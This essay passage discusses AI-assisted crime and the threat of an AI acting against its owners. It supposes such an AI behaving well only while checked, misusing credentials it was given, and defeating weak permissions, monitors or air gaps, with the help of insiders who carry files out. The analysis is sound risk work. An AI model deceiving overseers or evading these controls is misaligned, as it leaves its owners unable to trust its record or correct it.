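The argument largely fails for criminals, as its main proponents agree. Kapoor and Narayanan base their case about misuse on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Permissions still limit attackers who can't get around them, but approval procedures slow only the defenders. Criminals can also tolerate much worse software. A bank can't use a program that works one time in 20, but a thief who tries it on 1,000 companies may get into 50. An AI that fails Epoch's employee test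 could still be good enough for that. But the thief still has to turn stolen data into money, and better code helps less with that.

Unlike most thieves, an AI that acts against its owners' wishes may already have credentials that its owners gave it. It could also ask for permission like a cooperative AI and behave well while people were checking. Its good record would then show only how it acts when it expects to be checked. The 1,900 successful changes that would justify trusting an honest system would be poor evidence here, because the calculation holds only if the next change resembles the previous ones.

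Code review limits such an AI less as its code gets harder for reviewers to understand. Narrow permissions, independent monitoring and requiring a second person to approve dangerous actions depend less on people understanding the code, though a skilled AI can still defeat badly built versions of them. Keeping a system off the network doesn't depend on that understanding at all, but it only works as long as nobody with access agrees to carry files across for the AI.
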